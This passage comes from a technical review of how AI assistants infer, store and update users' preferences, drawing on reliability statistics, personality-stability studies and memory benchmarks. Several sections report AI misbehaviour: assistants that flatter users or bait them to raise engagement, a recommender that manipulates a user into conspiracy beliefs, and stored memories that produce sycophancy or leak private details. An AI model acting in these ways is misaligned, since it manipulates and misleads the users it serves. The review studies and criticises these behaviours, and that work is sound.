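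reliability = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.33/*s* + 0.40/(*sm*)).

In a single session, *s* is 1 and more messages reduce only the last term. Ten messages raise the reliability from 0.27 to 0.42. Unlimited messages would remove the error but leave the state, so the reliability could never rise above 0.27/(0.27 + 0.33), or 0.45. If a user at a bus stop asks for shorter answers fifty times, the software can estimate precisely what the user wants there, but much less precisely what the user usually wants.

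Under the same assumptions, two messages from different days are slightly more reliable than ten from one session. Three messages from three different days have a reliability of 0.53, which a single session can't reach however many messages it contains. A rule such as "save a preference after three similar requests" should therefore require that the requests come from different days.

A user can get around this limit by saying, "I always want short answers." That message summarises many occasions, much as a personality questionnaire does. *How Stable, Really?* reviews experience-sampling studies by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which participants repeatedly described their recent behaviour. Participants' self-reported traits generally predicted their average behaviour. A plain statement about the future should probably go into the profile at once, where the user can correct it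 later.

### The Chameleon study

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to online writing. Its dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016. They were written by 1,667 users, who each contributed one post from each of three subreddits (forums for particular topics).

The researchers analysed each post in two ways. A program matched its words against dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and GPT-4o picked out revealing passages and interpreted them. GPT-4o then used each set of results to answer 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author. The answers produced scores on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

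The average ICC was 0.26 with the dictionary method and 0.28 with the other method, so 72% to 74% of the variance was within persons. Harry and colleagues concluded that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do.

The data don't support that conclusion, because the 74% includes measurement error as well as state. Each user had only one post per subreddit, so the design can't separate the two. Even if the 74% is accurate, it is only an upper limit on the state's share. The error also looks very large. When the two methods scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores had an average correlation of 0.06. If both methods measured the same quality equally well and made independent errors, that correlation would equal the share of variance due to trait and state together, about 6%.

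Harry and colleagues acknowledge the low correlation but point out that the methods agree much better on the shape of each post's profile across all 26 scales, with an average correlation of 0.71. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the profiles of two unrelated posts would probably correlate well too. Their formula compares the scores without first standardizing the scales, and nearly everyone scores higher on benevolence than on gambling.

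They also give three reasons why the variation within persons isn't just noise:

- The ICCs are nearly the same on all 26 scales, whereas noise should make them vary.
- The two methods produce similar ICCs.
- Posts differ between subreddits in ways that earlier research would predict. Both methods found more neuroticism in posts on forums about depression and suicide, and more concern with achievement and security in posts about personal finance.

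The first two fail for the same reason. An average of three posts contains a third of the within-person variance, so users' averages would vary by that amount even if the users didn't differ at all. Without a correction for this, the ICC would be (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.25, for every scale and both methods. The reported ICCs are at or just above that value, from 0.25 to 0.31. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having so few posts per user inflates the 26%.

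The third reason has some merit, since random noise wouldn't produce higher neuroticism scores in the forums where we'd expect them. But GPT-4o may give a high score to any post about suicide, regardless of the author's personality. A difference between two forums' average scores also doesn't show how much of the variance comes from temporary states.

Harry and colleagues sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two. This result has a similar weakness, because the figure would be 97% if the types were equally common and posts fell into them at random.

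In *Personas Are Not People*, two of the Reddit researchers, Harry and Feng (2026), reanalyzed the data. After correcting for the small number of posts, they found an average ICC of only 0.013 across the five main personality traits. Stable differences between users would therefore account for about 1% of the variance rather than 26%. They interpret nearly all the rest as people responding to situations, although they note in an appendix that it also includes noise from individual posts.

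Measurement error better explains much of it. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* repeatedly assessed the same five traits in a laboratory and found ICCs from 0.29 to 0.56. People seem to have fairly stable personalities that this way of reading Reddit posts mostly misses. With an ICC of 0.013, a developer would need about 300 posts from a user to reach a reliability of 0.80. This is a reason not to let a language model write a psychological profile from a few chats, but it doesn't show how stable users' preferences are.

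### Do models respond to a user's state?

Harry and colleagues also tested three language models and three reward models with the six psychological types. Each language model answered 127 questions about opinions and dilemmas, once without a profile and once with a profile of each type. Adding a profile changed the answers by about 21% on a measure of meaning, and the change was about the same size for all six types. The researchers conclude that the models are "state-blind" and give distressed and confident users essentially the same answer.

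But the prompts told the models to be the person in the profile. The experiment therefore measured how well the models play a role, not how they would help that person, for example whether they would answer an anxious user gently. Changes of similar size can also go in different directions. Even in the most similar pairs, answers written for two different types differed by about 17 to 18%.

The reward models scored one fixed answer to each question, with and without the user's profile. For distressed users, one model raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations and another lowered them by 1.12. Harry and colleagues consider any change a flaw because the answer is the same. But GPT-4o wrote the answers without seeing a profile, and an answer that is good for one person can be poor for another, so a useful reward model should sometimes give a generic answer a lower score when the user is in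 distress.

The disagreement between the reward models is still worrying, since they can't all be right about what distressed users like, but its effect on training is less clear. Most of the shift seems to come from the presence of a profile, because the model that lowered the scores of answers to distressed users by 1.12 also lowered them by 1.02 for confident, ambitious users. Training usually compares several answers to the same request from the same user, and a shift that affects them all equally doesn't change which one scores highest. The study didn't test whether a profile changes the ranking.

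### Preferences that hold in one context

Some of what looks like a passing state is a lasting preference that applies only in certain situations. In 1995, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that behaviour varies systematically from one situation to another, in patterns that psychologists often write as if–then rules. For example, if a user is fixing a program, they may want only code, but if they are planning a holiday, they may want three pages, so an average of the two preferences would suit neither task.

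Fleeson treated a trait as a distribution of states, with a typical level and a spread. He and Gallagher found that states varied more within a person than between people, and that some people varied more than others. A user's profile could record this spread as well as the typical level. For example, a user who wants 200 words give or take 150 might welcome a question about length, which would be unnecessary if the spread were only 20.

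Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain how to model such patterns. The basic theory treats situations as random, which means that researchers don't need to know what they are. Everything particular to an occasion then goes into the state, including any habit the person shows each time that situation comes up. If researchers instead choose some situations in advance and observe each person in them more than once, they can give every person a separate trait for each:

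observation = trait in this context + state + error.

In their example, 425 people described both their online and offline personalities on two occasions, about 11 days apart. The repetition is necessary because one description of each can't show whether a difference between them will recur.

Modeling separate traits for each context can speed up learning within a context. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.33 assigned to states earlier comes from preferences tied to a context, and that each session supplies one observation. Within one context, the stable share is then 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.42, and six sessions give a reliability of 0.81. Reaching about the same reliability took eleven sessions when each came from a random situation. But evidence from one context is less informative about the others. However many coding sessions the software observes, the reliability of its estimate of the user's general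 taste can't exceed 0.27/0.42, or about 0.64.

The developer also has to choose how finely to divide contexts. "Programming" and "everything else" may be too coarse, but fifty categories would leave most users with one or two sessions in each. A reasonable compromise is to start each new context at the user's general estimate, just as the general estimate starts at the population average, and adjust it as evidence from that context accumulates.

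A user profile that doesn't record context limits even a very good model. Harry and Feng prove that a simulation with a fixed persona can't reproduce how a particular person's reactions differ from those of similar people if neither the persona nor the choice of context contains information about those differences. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a model can't use information it doesn't have. A profile that says "short answers at work, long ones at home" could still capture such differences, because it includes information from observing the user in both places.

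Their experiments suggest that a language model can't be relied on to guess such rules. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 imitate reactions to advertisements for a medical trial and compared the results with a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. For one of the advertisements, they examined how trust in the healthcare system changed people's reactions. With a fixed persona, the simulation got the direction of five out of six effects right. After the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme, it got none right. A developer who learns that a user likes brevity in code reviews should therefore be cautious about asking a model what that implies for travel plans.

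### Preferences that change

Traits can also change, as when a beginner who wanted every step explained becomes an expert who wants only the command. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) revised the theory in *A Theory of States and Traits*, using probability to define the states and traits of a "person-at-time-*t*". A trait therefore describes someone at a particular time and can be different a year later. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, a study of smokers' moods, accordingly lists three reasons why one person's scores vary over time: the trait has changed, the state has fluctuated, or the measurement was imprecise.

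An ordinary average adapts badly to a changed trait. If a user has wanted 300 words in fifty sessions and then switches permanently to 100, the average needs another fifty sessions to get halfway. The usual remedy is to forget old evidence gradually:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (latest session − old estimate).

The forgetting rate *k* stays constant, whereas in an average each new session counts for less than the one before, as in the last column of the earlier table. The estimate gets halfway to the new preference in about seven sessions with *k* = 0.1 and in two with *k* = 0.3. But faster forgetting means relying on less evidence. If the trait doesn't change and ρ is 0.27, reliability settles at 0.88 with the slower rate and 0.68 with the faster one.

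A high rate would suit Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated users, but with real users it would also make the model adapt to every trip they take. Even at the slower rate, ten sessions on a phone would move the model 65% of the way toward shorter answers.

Another approach is to update the estimate slowly and watch for signs that it has become wrong. A cumulative sum, for example, adds up how far each session falls below the estimate, minus an allowance for ordinary variation, and is never allowed to fall below zero. Suppose the estimate is that a user wants 300-word answers, the allowance is 50 words, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 500. A single request for 100 words adds 150, which a few normal sessions cancel out. Four in a row add 600 and set off the alarm. The software could then ask whether the user wants shorter answers from now on.

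Asking the user is useful because a new taste and a long trip set off the same alarm, and the software can't distinguish them until the user comes home. If the software has kept the old estimate, it can restore that estimate when the requests return to normal.

Trips also cause a problem for the earlier calculations, which assumed that every session had an independent state. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* uses a model in which part of the state carries over from one occasion to the next. If the states of neighbouring sessions have a 0.8 correlation, and the shares of trait, state and error are the same as above, eleven one-message sessions have a reliability of 0.57 instead of 0.80. Eleven sessions spread over several months would come much closer to 0.80 than eleven in a week.

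### Impulses that users don't endorse

All these models estimate what a person consistently does, which may not be what the person wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

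Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each post or video, the impulsive self takes over with probability *p* and automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time.

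If an item costs one unit of time and is worth *v* units while the reflective self still wants more, then on average

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

net value = *v*/(1 − *q*) − session length.

The first term of the session length counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts the items viewed after the user had had enough. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.8. When *p* is 0.5, the user views six items on average and gains 1.5 units. If the platform makes its content more tempting and *p* rises to 0.7, the session grows to 7.3 items, but the gain falls to less than 0.2. At 0.75, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stops opening the site. A company tracking session lengths would see them rise steadily until its users suddenly left.

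The problem in this model comes from assuming that behaviour reveals preference, not from greed, since the platform only wants its users to be happy. More time on the platform can also be a good sign. If *q* rises, sessions get longer because people want more, and they are better off. The platform therefore can't tell from session length alone whether users are better off.

An assistant that flatters its users, or ends every answer with a tempting offer, might raise *p* in the same way. Collecting more sessions wouldn't reveal this. Someone who reacts to flattery with a heart every day for a year does so very reliably, so the formulas above would classify the tendency as a trait with high confidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behaviour with small amounts of other data. For an assistant, this could mean asking a few users a week later whether a conversation had been worth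 their time.

Their work is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the two selves disagree. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences should take priority. Someone who spends an evening in idle chat with an assistant may regret it the next morning and still have wanted it, and it isn't obvious that the later judgment should always override the earlier one.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

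In the models so far, the software only infers the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers software that can also change them. In its model, a person's current state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they score each action. Each action can change θ, so a person may judge the result with a different θ from the one they had when they made the request.

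In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will choose to convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks pursue roughly this objective.

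Holding on to Bob's original preferences prevents the conversion but creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. A profile that never discards old preferences could have a similar effect, because a user who always gets short answers has little chance to find out that they would now like longer ones.

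One study compared eight ways of deciding which judgment should count, such as the person's judgment at the start or their judgment at each moment. Each either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action was to do nothing.

Better statistics could help measure how much influence the system has. A developer could withhold a learned change from some users at random and see whether the other users' preferences drift away from theirs. This wouldn't show whether the influence is acceptable, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a welcome change can produce the same numbers. If Bob is learning the piano, hates his first week of scales, and is glad of them ever after, his scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example.

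## Benchmarks and trials of models that learn individual preferences

The statistical models above need numbers, such as the answer length a user wanted in each session. Most assistants that remember their users don't keep such numbers. Instead, a language model reads past conversations, or notes about them, and infers what the user wants today. Researchers mostly test this ability on invented users, because they can't look up a real person's true preferences.

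### Preferences that depend on context

Suppose a researcher wants help revising a paper. The revision should focus on classical methods if the co-author is Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer techniques before, but use computational methods if it is Dr. Park, who argued for them. The new request names only the co-author, so the model has to work out that person's preferences from earlier sessions.

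The example comes from *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which contains 756 such histories, each with eight past sessions and one new request. A language model plays the user, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 against a hidden preference and hinting at what is wrong until an answer scores 10. In a third of the histories, the user had the opposite preference in a different context, and in another third, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context.

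The model under test has to state the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o then splits the true preference and the model's guess into separate requirements and compares them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before. About 49% of the requirements it stated were right, and it found 65% of the true ones.

The models were much better at following a preference than at finding it. When Kim and colleagues told them the preference, nine of the ten gave answers scoring about 8.7 or more out of 10. Showing them only the relevant past sessions also helped, raising Claude's combined score for precision and recall from 56 to 76. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst guesses, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

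Most models did best on the CUPID histories in which the preference had changed, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because models rely on the latest sessions, and in those histories the current preference always comes last. A model that does this would mistake what a user wants during a week of travel for a lasting change in taste. CUPID can't test for this error because none of its users departs from a preference and then returns to it.

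PrefEval, an earlier benchmark, tests the easier task of following a preference that the user gave much earlier in a long conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) criticises it for using isolated preferences and marking each answer only as a pass or a fail. A model can do well on this test by recalling what the user said, without checking whether it still holds.

### Preferences that change without notice

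*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when a user's preferences have changed. In one item, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the job but doesn't say that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model chooses among five answers, one of which suits her old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation.

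Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so the answer that looks best at first is usually wrong.

Models were consistently but only slightly less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Most of these mistakes therefore had some cause other than reliance on the outdated preference.

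A smaller experiment tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help (27.0% and 58.0%), so the length of the history wasn't the obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. But GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong after effectively being told the answer, so a failure to notice change explains only part of its low score.

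It's also unclear how readily an assistant should infer that a user's preferences have changed. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do, rated six preferences that it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of 470 events came with a large shift, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share of lasting changes may be even lower, because a mood or a careless answer could also move the ratings.

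An assistant that kept the old preference after a life event would therefore usually be right. But 59% of the benchmark's questions concern changed preferences, so a developer who tuned a model to score well on it might get an assistant that rewrites a user's profile whenever the user mentions a new job.

### Plans that have expired

Some preferences end on a predictable date. Someone planning a cruise, for example, wants to hear about cruises only until the trip is over. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stop using such interests when they expire.

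The researchers created 200 users from more than a million records of likes, skips and other actions on Meta's social media. An explicit action, such as a like, was worth 1 point, and an implicit one, such as a long look, was worth 0.5. An interest counted as a lasting preference if it had 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term intent needed only 3 points. As described, this rule counts actions rather than days, so a hundred long looks in one weekend could count as a lasting preference. GPT-5.5 then wrote chats, posts and calendar entries to fit each user.

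The table shows how GPT-5.5 did on questions asked after a short-term interest had expired. The last column is an average over all the benchmark's tasks.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 73% | 417,000 |
| Notes that it had written and kept revising | 80% | 5,300 |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0, a commercial memory system | 57% | 3,600 |

With Mem0, 51% of the answers relied on an outdated interest, compared with 26% for the notes. Retrieval selects stored facts that resemble the request, and an expired fact resembles it as much as a current one. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user whose diet changed. A model that kept rewriting a summary had crossed out spicy food and pork. Retrieval worked less well for her, mostly because it failed to return stored facts.

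Retrieval also did badly in HorizonBench. Replacing the full history with the ten best keyword matches cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have (18.5% compared with 22.1%), because a chat about a promotion, for example, shares few words with a question about being liked.

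But notes didn't help in HorizonBench, where GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 scored 21.5% and 42.0% from their own notes, lower than when they read the same conversations. A model can handle the other benchmark's expired plan by deleting a line from its notes, but for HorizonBench's new chief executive, it has to guess correctly what she now wants and write that down. If it guesses wrong, the guess replaces the evidence that could have corrected it.

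### Designs that separate the lasting from the passing

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a user's stable persona from the episode, meaning the current request. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices between two answers into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a possible reason for the choice. The software then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a codebook shared by all users. Because the codebook has a limited number of entries, this step should remove the details of the occasion, so a manager who picks the terser memo and a shopper who picks the terser product comparison may get the same entry. Another model combines the user's entries with the current request to generate a description of what the user would want in an answer. A judge model uses the description to predict which of two answers the user will choose.

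On PRISM, a collection of choices by 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the predictions were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a judge given no information about the user. Removing the codebook lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 57.6% on PRISM and from 66.1% to 62.7% on data from Chatbot Arena users. The error margins overlap in both cases, so this is only suggestive evidence that the codebook helps.

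A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar requests supports the design better. EpiPersona's accuracy was about 4 points lower when the new request was unlike the user's earlier ones, while two methods based on written personas lost 14 and 18 points. This should happen if the codebook keeps what carries over between situations. But the training objective doesn't require a person's entries to stay the same from one day to the next, so an entry could record a mood that lasted through all the conversations the system processed.

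TAP-PER, from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, uses two learned prefixes. A prefix is a short series of vectors that the model processes before the request as if they were words. One prefix belongs to the user and is the same for every request. The researchers call it the "user-state" prefix, although it stands for traits. The software computes the other prefix afresh for each request from the user's past records. A small network scores each record for relevance and then lowers the score with age:

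adjusted score = relevance − λ₁ log(1 + time since the record) − λ₂ log(1 + number of records back).

Training sets the two λ values. A record's weight grows exponentially with its adjusted score, so the time term multiplies the weight by (1 + time)^(−λ₁). If λ₁ were 0.5 and time were measured in days, a month-old record would keep 18% of its weight and a year-old one 5%. The forgetting rate falls as a record ages, rather than staying constant.

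The user's own prefix mattered more for choosing the tags a user would give a film, where accuracy was 75.1% with both prefixes, 73.3% with only the user's own and 65.7% with only the one built from records. The prefix built from records mattered more for predicting star ratings, where the average error was 0.170 stars with both, 0.188 with only the one built from records and 0.241 with only the user's own.

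These ablations show that both kinds of information are useful, but not that keeping them separate helps, because removing a prefix also removes information and trainable parameters. A fairer test would compare the two prefixes with a single prefix of the same total size, trained on both kinds of information.

Neither system follows how a user's state develops during a conversation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built one that does, called PUMA. Their example is a patient who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping, and each calls for a different reply. PUMA keeps a set of probabilities over such hidden states, separate from its memory of facts and preferences. At each turn it predicts how its last reply affected the patient and then revises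 the probabilities in light of what the patient says. It chooses the kind of reply with the lowest value of

*G* = expected uncertainty about the user's next state + expected mismatch between the user's next message and the outcome the system prefers.

On counselling benchmarks with labelled states, PUMA tracked the states better than other systems and had better results over whole conversations. The design suits temporary states because a state such as being in a hurry can shape today's answers without being stored in a profile. But the developer decides which outcome the system prefers, and a system that plans several turns ahead to change a user's state raises the problem of influence that Carroll and colleagues described.

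*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a person's core preferences are stable and don't depend on the next request. Its system reads whatever is known about a user and writes one short summary. In training, a summary earns a higher reward the more it helps a model tell the answers the user preferred from those they rejected. Any model, including commercial ones, can then read the summary, which is up to ten times shorter than the material it replaces. Because the system infers the summary only once, a mood present in the evidence would remain in the summary until somebody ran the process again.

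### Records, profiles and adapters compared

Cao and colleagues also compared the main places to keep a preference, using the same eight-billion-parameter model for each.

| Task | Retrieved records | Written profile | Adapter for each user | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| Sorting news articles (accuracy) | 80.3% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
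| Tagging films (accuracy) | 59.8% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Predicting star ratings (average error) | 0.375 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.170 |

The adapter was clearly better than text for film tags and star ratings, probably because habits such as how generously someone rates are hard to put into words. It had no real advantage on the other two tasks. Combining methods could also reduce accuracy, as when adding retrieved records to the adapter lowered its accuracy on film tags from 67.9% to 54.2%. All these tasks score a model on how well it predicts what a person did, and none includes a user who asks the system to stop doing something.

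For that, other properties matter more than accuracy.

| Place | How fast a correction works | What the user can see and delete | Cost | Harm from a wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | At once, but the old record can come back | Every record, though not which ones an answer will use | A few thousand tokens per request | Errors whenever the record resembles the request |
| Written profile | As soon as someone edits the line | Every line | A few thousand tokens per request | Can affect any conversation, but is easy to find |
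| Adapter | After retraining | Only the adapter as a whole | About 4.2 million numbers per user, plus training | Can affect any answer, and nobody can point to the cause |
| TAP-PER | After a short retraining | The records, but only the whole of the user's prefix | About 32,000 numbers per user, plus stored records and a large shared network | Much the same as for an adapter |

TAP-PER's prefix is small enough to update often. When Cao and colleagues added new examples in five batches and retrained only the prefix, results improved steadily for writing scholarly titles, where each user had many records, and less for tagging films, where each batch held only a few. Deletion is harder because removing a record stops it from influencing the prefix built from records, but not the user's own prefix, which has already been trained on it.

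A written profile seems the best default, even though it degrades as a model keeps rewriting it. In PersonaMem-v3, each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. Doubling the space for notes raised the share of surviving facts from 83% to 91% but hardly improved the answers. Developers should therefore keep the original conversations where users allow, so that the software can check a doubtful line against its source.

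### True memories in the wrong place

A stored preference can do harm even when it is accurate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant has stored that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, so it recommends fast tracks. Researchers call this over-personalisation, and the paper found more of it in more capable models. Evidence from a wider range of models is mixed.

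*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories along with questions on unrelated subjects. The share of questions on which irrelevant memories distorted an answer ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. Larger versions of the same model weren't consistently better or worse.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. When they randomly swapped the memories between questions, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original.

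Their results on sycophancy are more troubling. Another 200 questions had answers that shouldn't depend on who asks, but the memories recorded the user's related belief, self-image or claim to expertise. The median failure rate was 98%, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 59%. Failures dropped substantially when the researchers turned the memories off.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of memory more directly by asking the same questions with and without it. Some of the questions contained factual mistakes related to the user's interests. On a scale where 100 means the model never gave in to the mistake, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four different memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Stored profiles therefore increase sycophancy, at least in these older models and on questions written to invite agreement.

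When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model select which memories were relevant enough to pass on, irrelevant intrusions like the sleep audio fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. This is probably because a user's belief about vaccines is relevant to a question about vaccines, so the filter keeps it. A strict similarity threshold cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%.

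Instructions on how to use memories gave a better balance. The best set, found by automatic search, told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as fact. A developer could go further and leave opinions out of the profile unless the user asks to save them. An assistant needs to know that a user is vegetarian to suggest dinner, but it rarely needs to know how good they think they are at business.

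The form of the memory also matters, and its effect varies by model. In PersonaMem-v3, Gemini 3.5 Flash exposed a private life event in 37% of answers when it had the user's full history and in under 7% when it had notes. Notes did not reduce this exposure for GPT-5.5, which became slightly worse overall at withholding personal details. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in its notes as safe to mention.

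*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows users replies that use their memories in different ways and trains a reward model on which ones they prefer. This makes sense for the sleep audio, where the user is the best judge. It is riskier for beliefs, because people may prefer the reply that agrees with them, as they did with GPT-4o.

### When to ask the user

An assistant that isn't sure whether a preference will last can ask, "Should I keep answers short from now on?" The reply can be very useful. In HorizonBench, one sentence stating the change in preference helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 more than the full history did.

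Questions also cost the user time. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a preference will last. Saving a passing preference does harm *H*, failing to save a lasting one does harm *B*, and asking costs *c*. Asking is then the best choice when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*H* and *c* < *pB*.

If a wrong entry would spoil ten answers, a missing one would make the user repeat themselves four times, and a question is as annoying as one bad answer, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.9. It should save nothing below that range and save without asking above it. The range is wide because one question annoys the user much less than months of slightly wrong answers.

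The software rarely needs to ask about some preferences, such as answer length, because it can adjust its estimate part of the way using the shrinkage formula and correct it later. It can't make a partial adjustment to whether someone is vegan. Questions are therefore most useful for facts that are either true or false and that affect many answers.

PUMA's formula for *G* instead counts any reduction in uncertainty as a benefit, even if every possible reply to a question would lead to the same action. A system that follows it could ask a hurried user how they are feeling when a short answer is right whatever the user replies. The system would do better to give the short answer and ask only when it is about to save something.

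Current models vary in how well they judge when to interrupt. PersonaMem-v3 let models send a user an unprompted message or stay silent. When there was no reason to write, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89% for staying silent, while GPT-5.5 scored 47% with the full history. Training on users' reactions may not improve this judgment, since it led Cursor's Composer to ask more questions and Meta's assistant to ask fewer.

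### What invented users leave out

The users in these benchmarks are in some ways easier to understand than real ones. In CUPID, every request names the person, place or tool that determines the preference, whereas someone typing at a bus stop seldom says where they are. The simulated users also keep giving feedback until the answer is perfect. Their conversations can be unrepresentative too. HorizonBench bases its mix of conversations on data about chatbot use in which emotional support, storytelling and romance make up about three-quarters of conversations.

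PersonaMem-v3 starts from real behaviour, but to protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each user from the pooled records of about ten people with similar interests. Jiang and colleagues traced 1,554 interests over time and found that 77% kept being reinforced, 13% faded and 8% were emerging. Some of the apparent changes could be switches from one person's records to another's. The records also cover only 30 days, which is too short to tell a lasting interest from a month-long one.

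A model may also have an unfair advantage on a benchmark if it wrote the simulated users. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in PersonaMem-v3 and had the best score for dropping expired interests. Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of advantage in their own benchmark and found no evidence of it, although Claude models wrote most of the data and a Claude model came first.

*AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations and memories checked by experts, also found that models struggle with changing preferences and with anything users only imply, so the main difficulties aren't just products of simulation. But real data, unlike simulated data, contain measurement error, which accounts for some of the 41% of people's choices that EpiPersona fails to predict. Researchers can't tell how much of that 41% a better model could predict until they show people the same pairs of answers twice.

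## Simulations of repeated learning from fallible users

Misreading a user can have more lasting effects in deployment than in a benchmark, where it only loses a point. A misread reaction can become training data, and the retrained model then produces the next day's conversations, so small errors can build up over weeks. Two sets of simulations followed models through many rounds of this cycle.

### A model that trains every night

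Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied models small enough to run on a phone, which could learn from their owner's reactions without sending them anywhere. There were 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, and the longest covered a simulated year. Each life repeated one cycle:

1. By day, the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from. These become lessons.
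3. At night, the software trains an adapter to imitate the lessons, along with a stock of recent ones.
4. The model goes to work the next day with the new adapter. On most mornings it also takes an exam on tasks it never learns from.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to buy a product that matched a request. The exam score was the average match between purchase and request, from 0 to 100. The untrained model scored about 13, mostly because it ran out of steps before buying anything on about 80% of the exam tasks.

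Kongsilp compared five judges, with five lives for each:

| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27 |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23 |
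| Separate reader (first version) | The request and the user's reaction, but not the result | 40 |
| No learning | | 14 |

The reader's score comes from a second batch of lives. In that batch, the true outcome led to a score of 62, and the model with the user's words led to 16. The first two judges show how well the others could do, but no deployed product could use them, because a company rarely knows the true outcome and nobody reads every reaction correctly.

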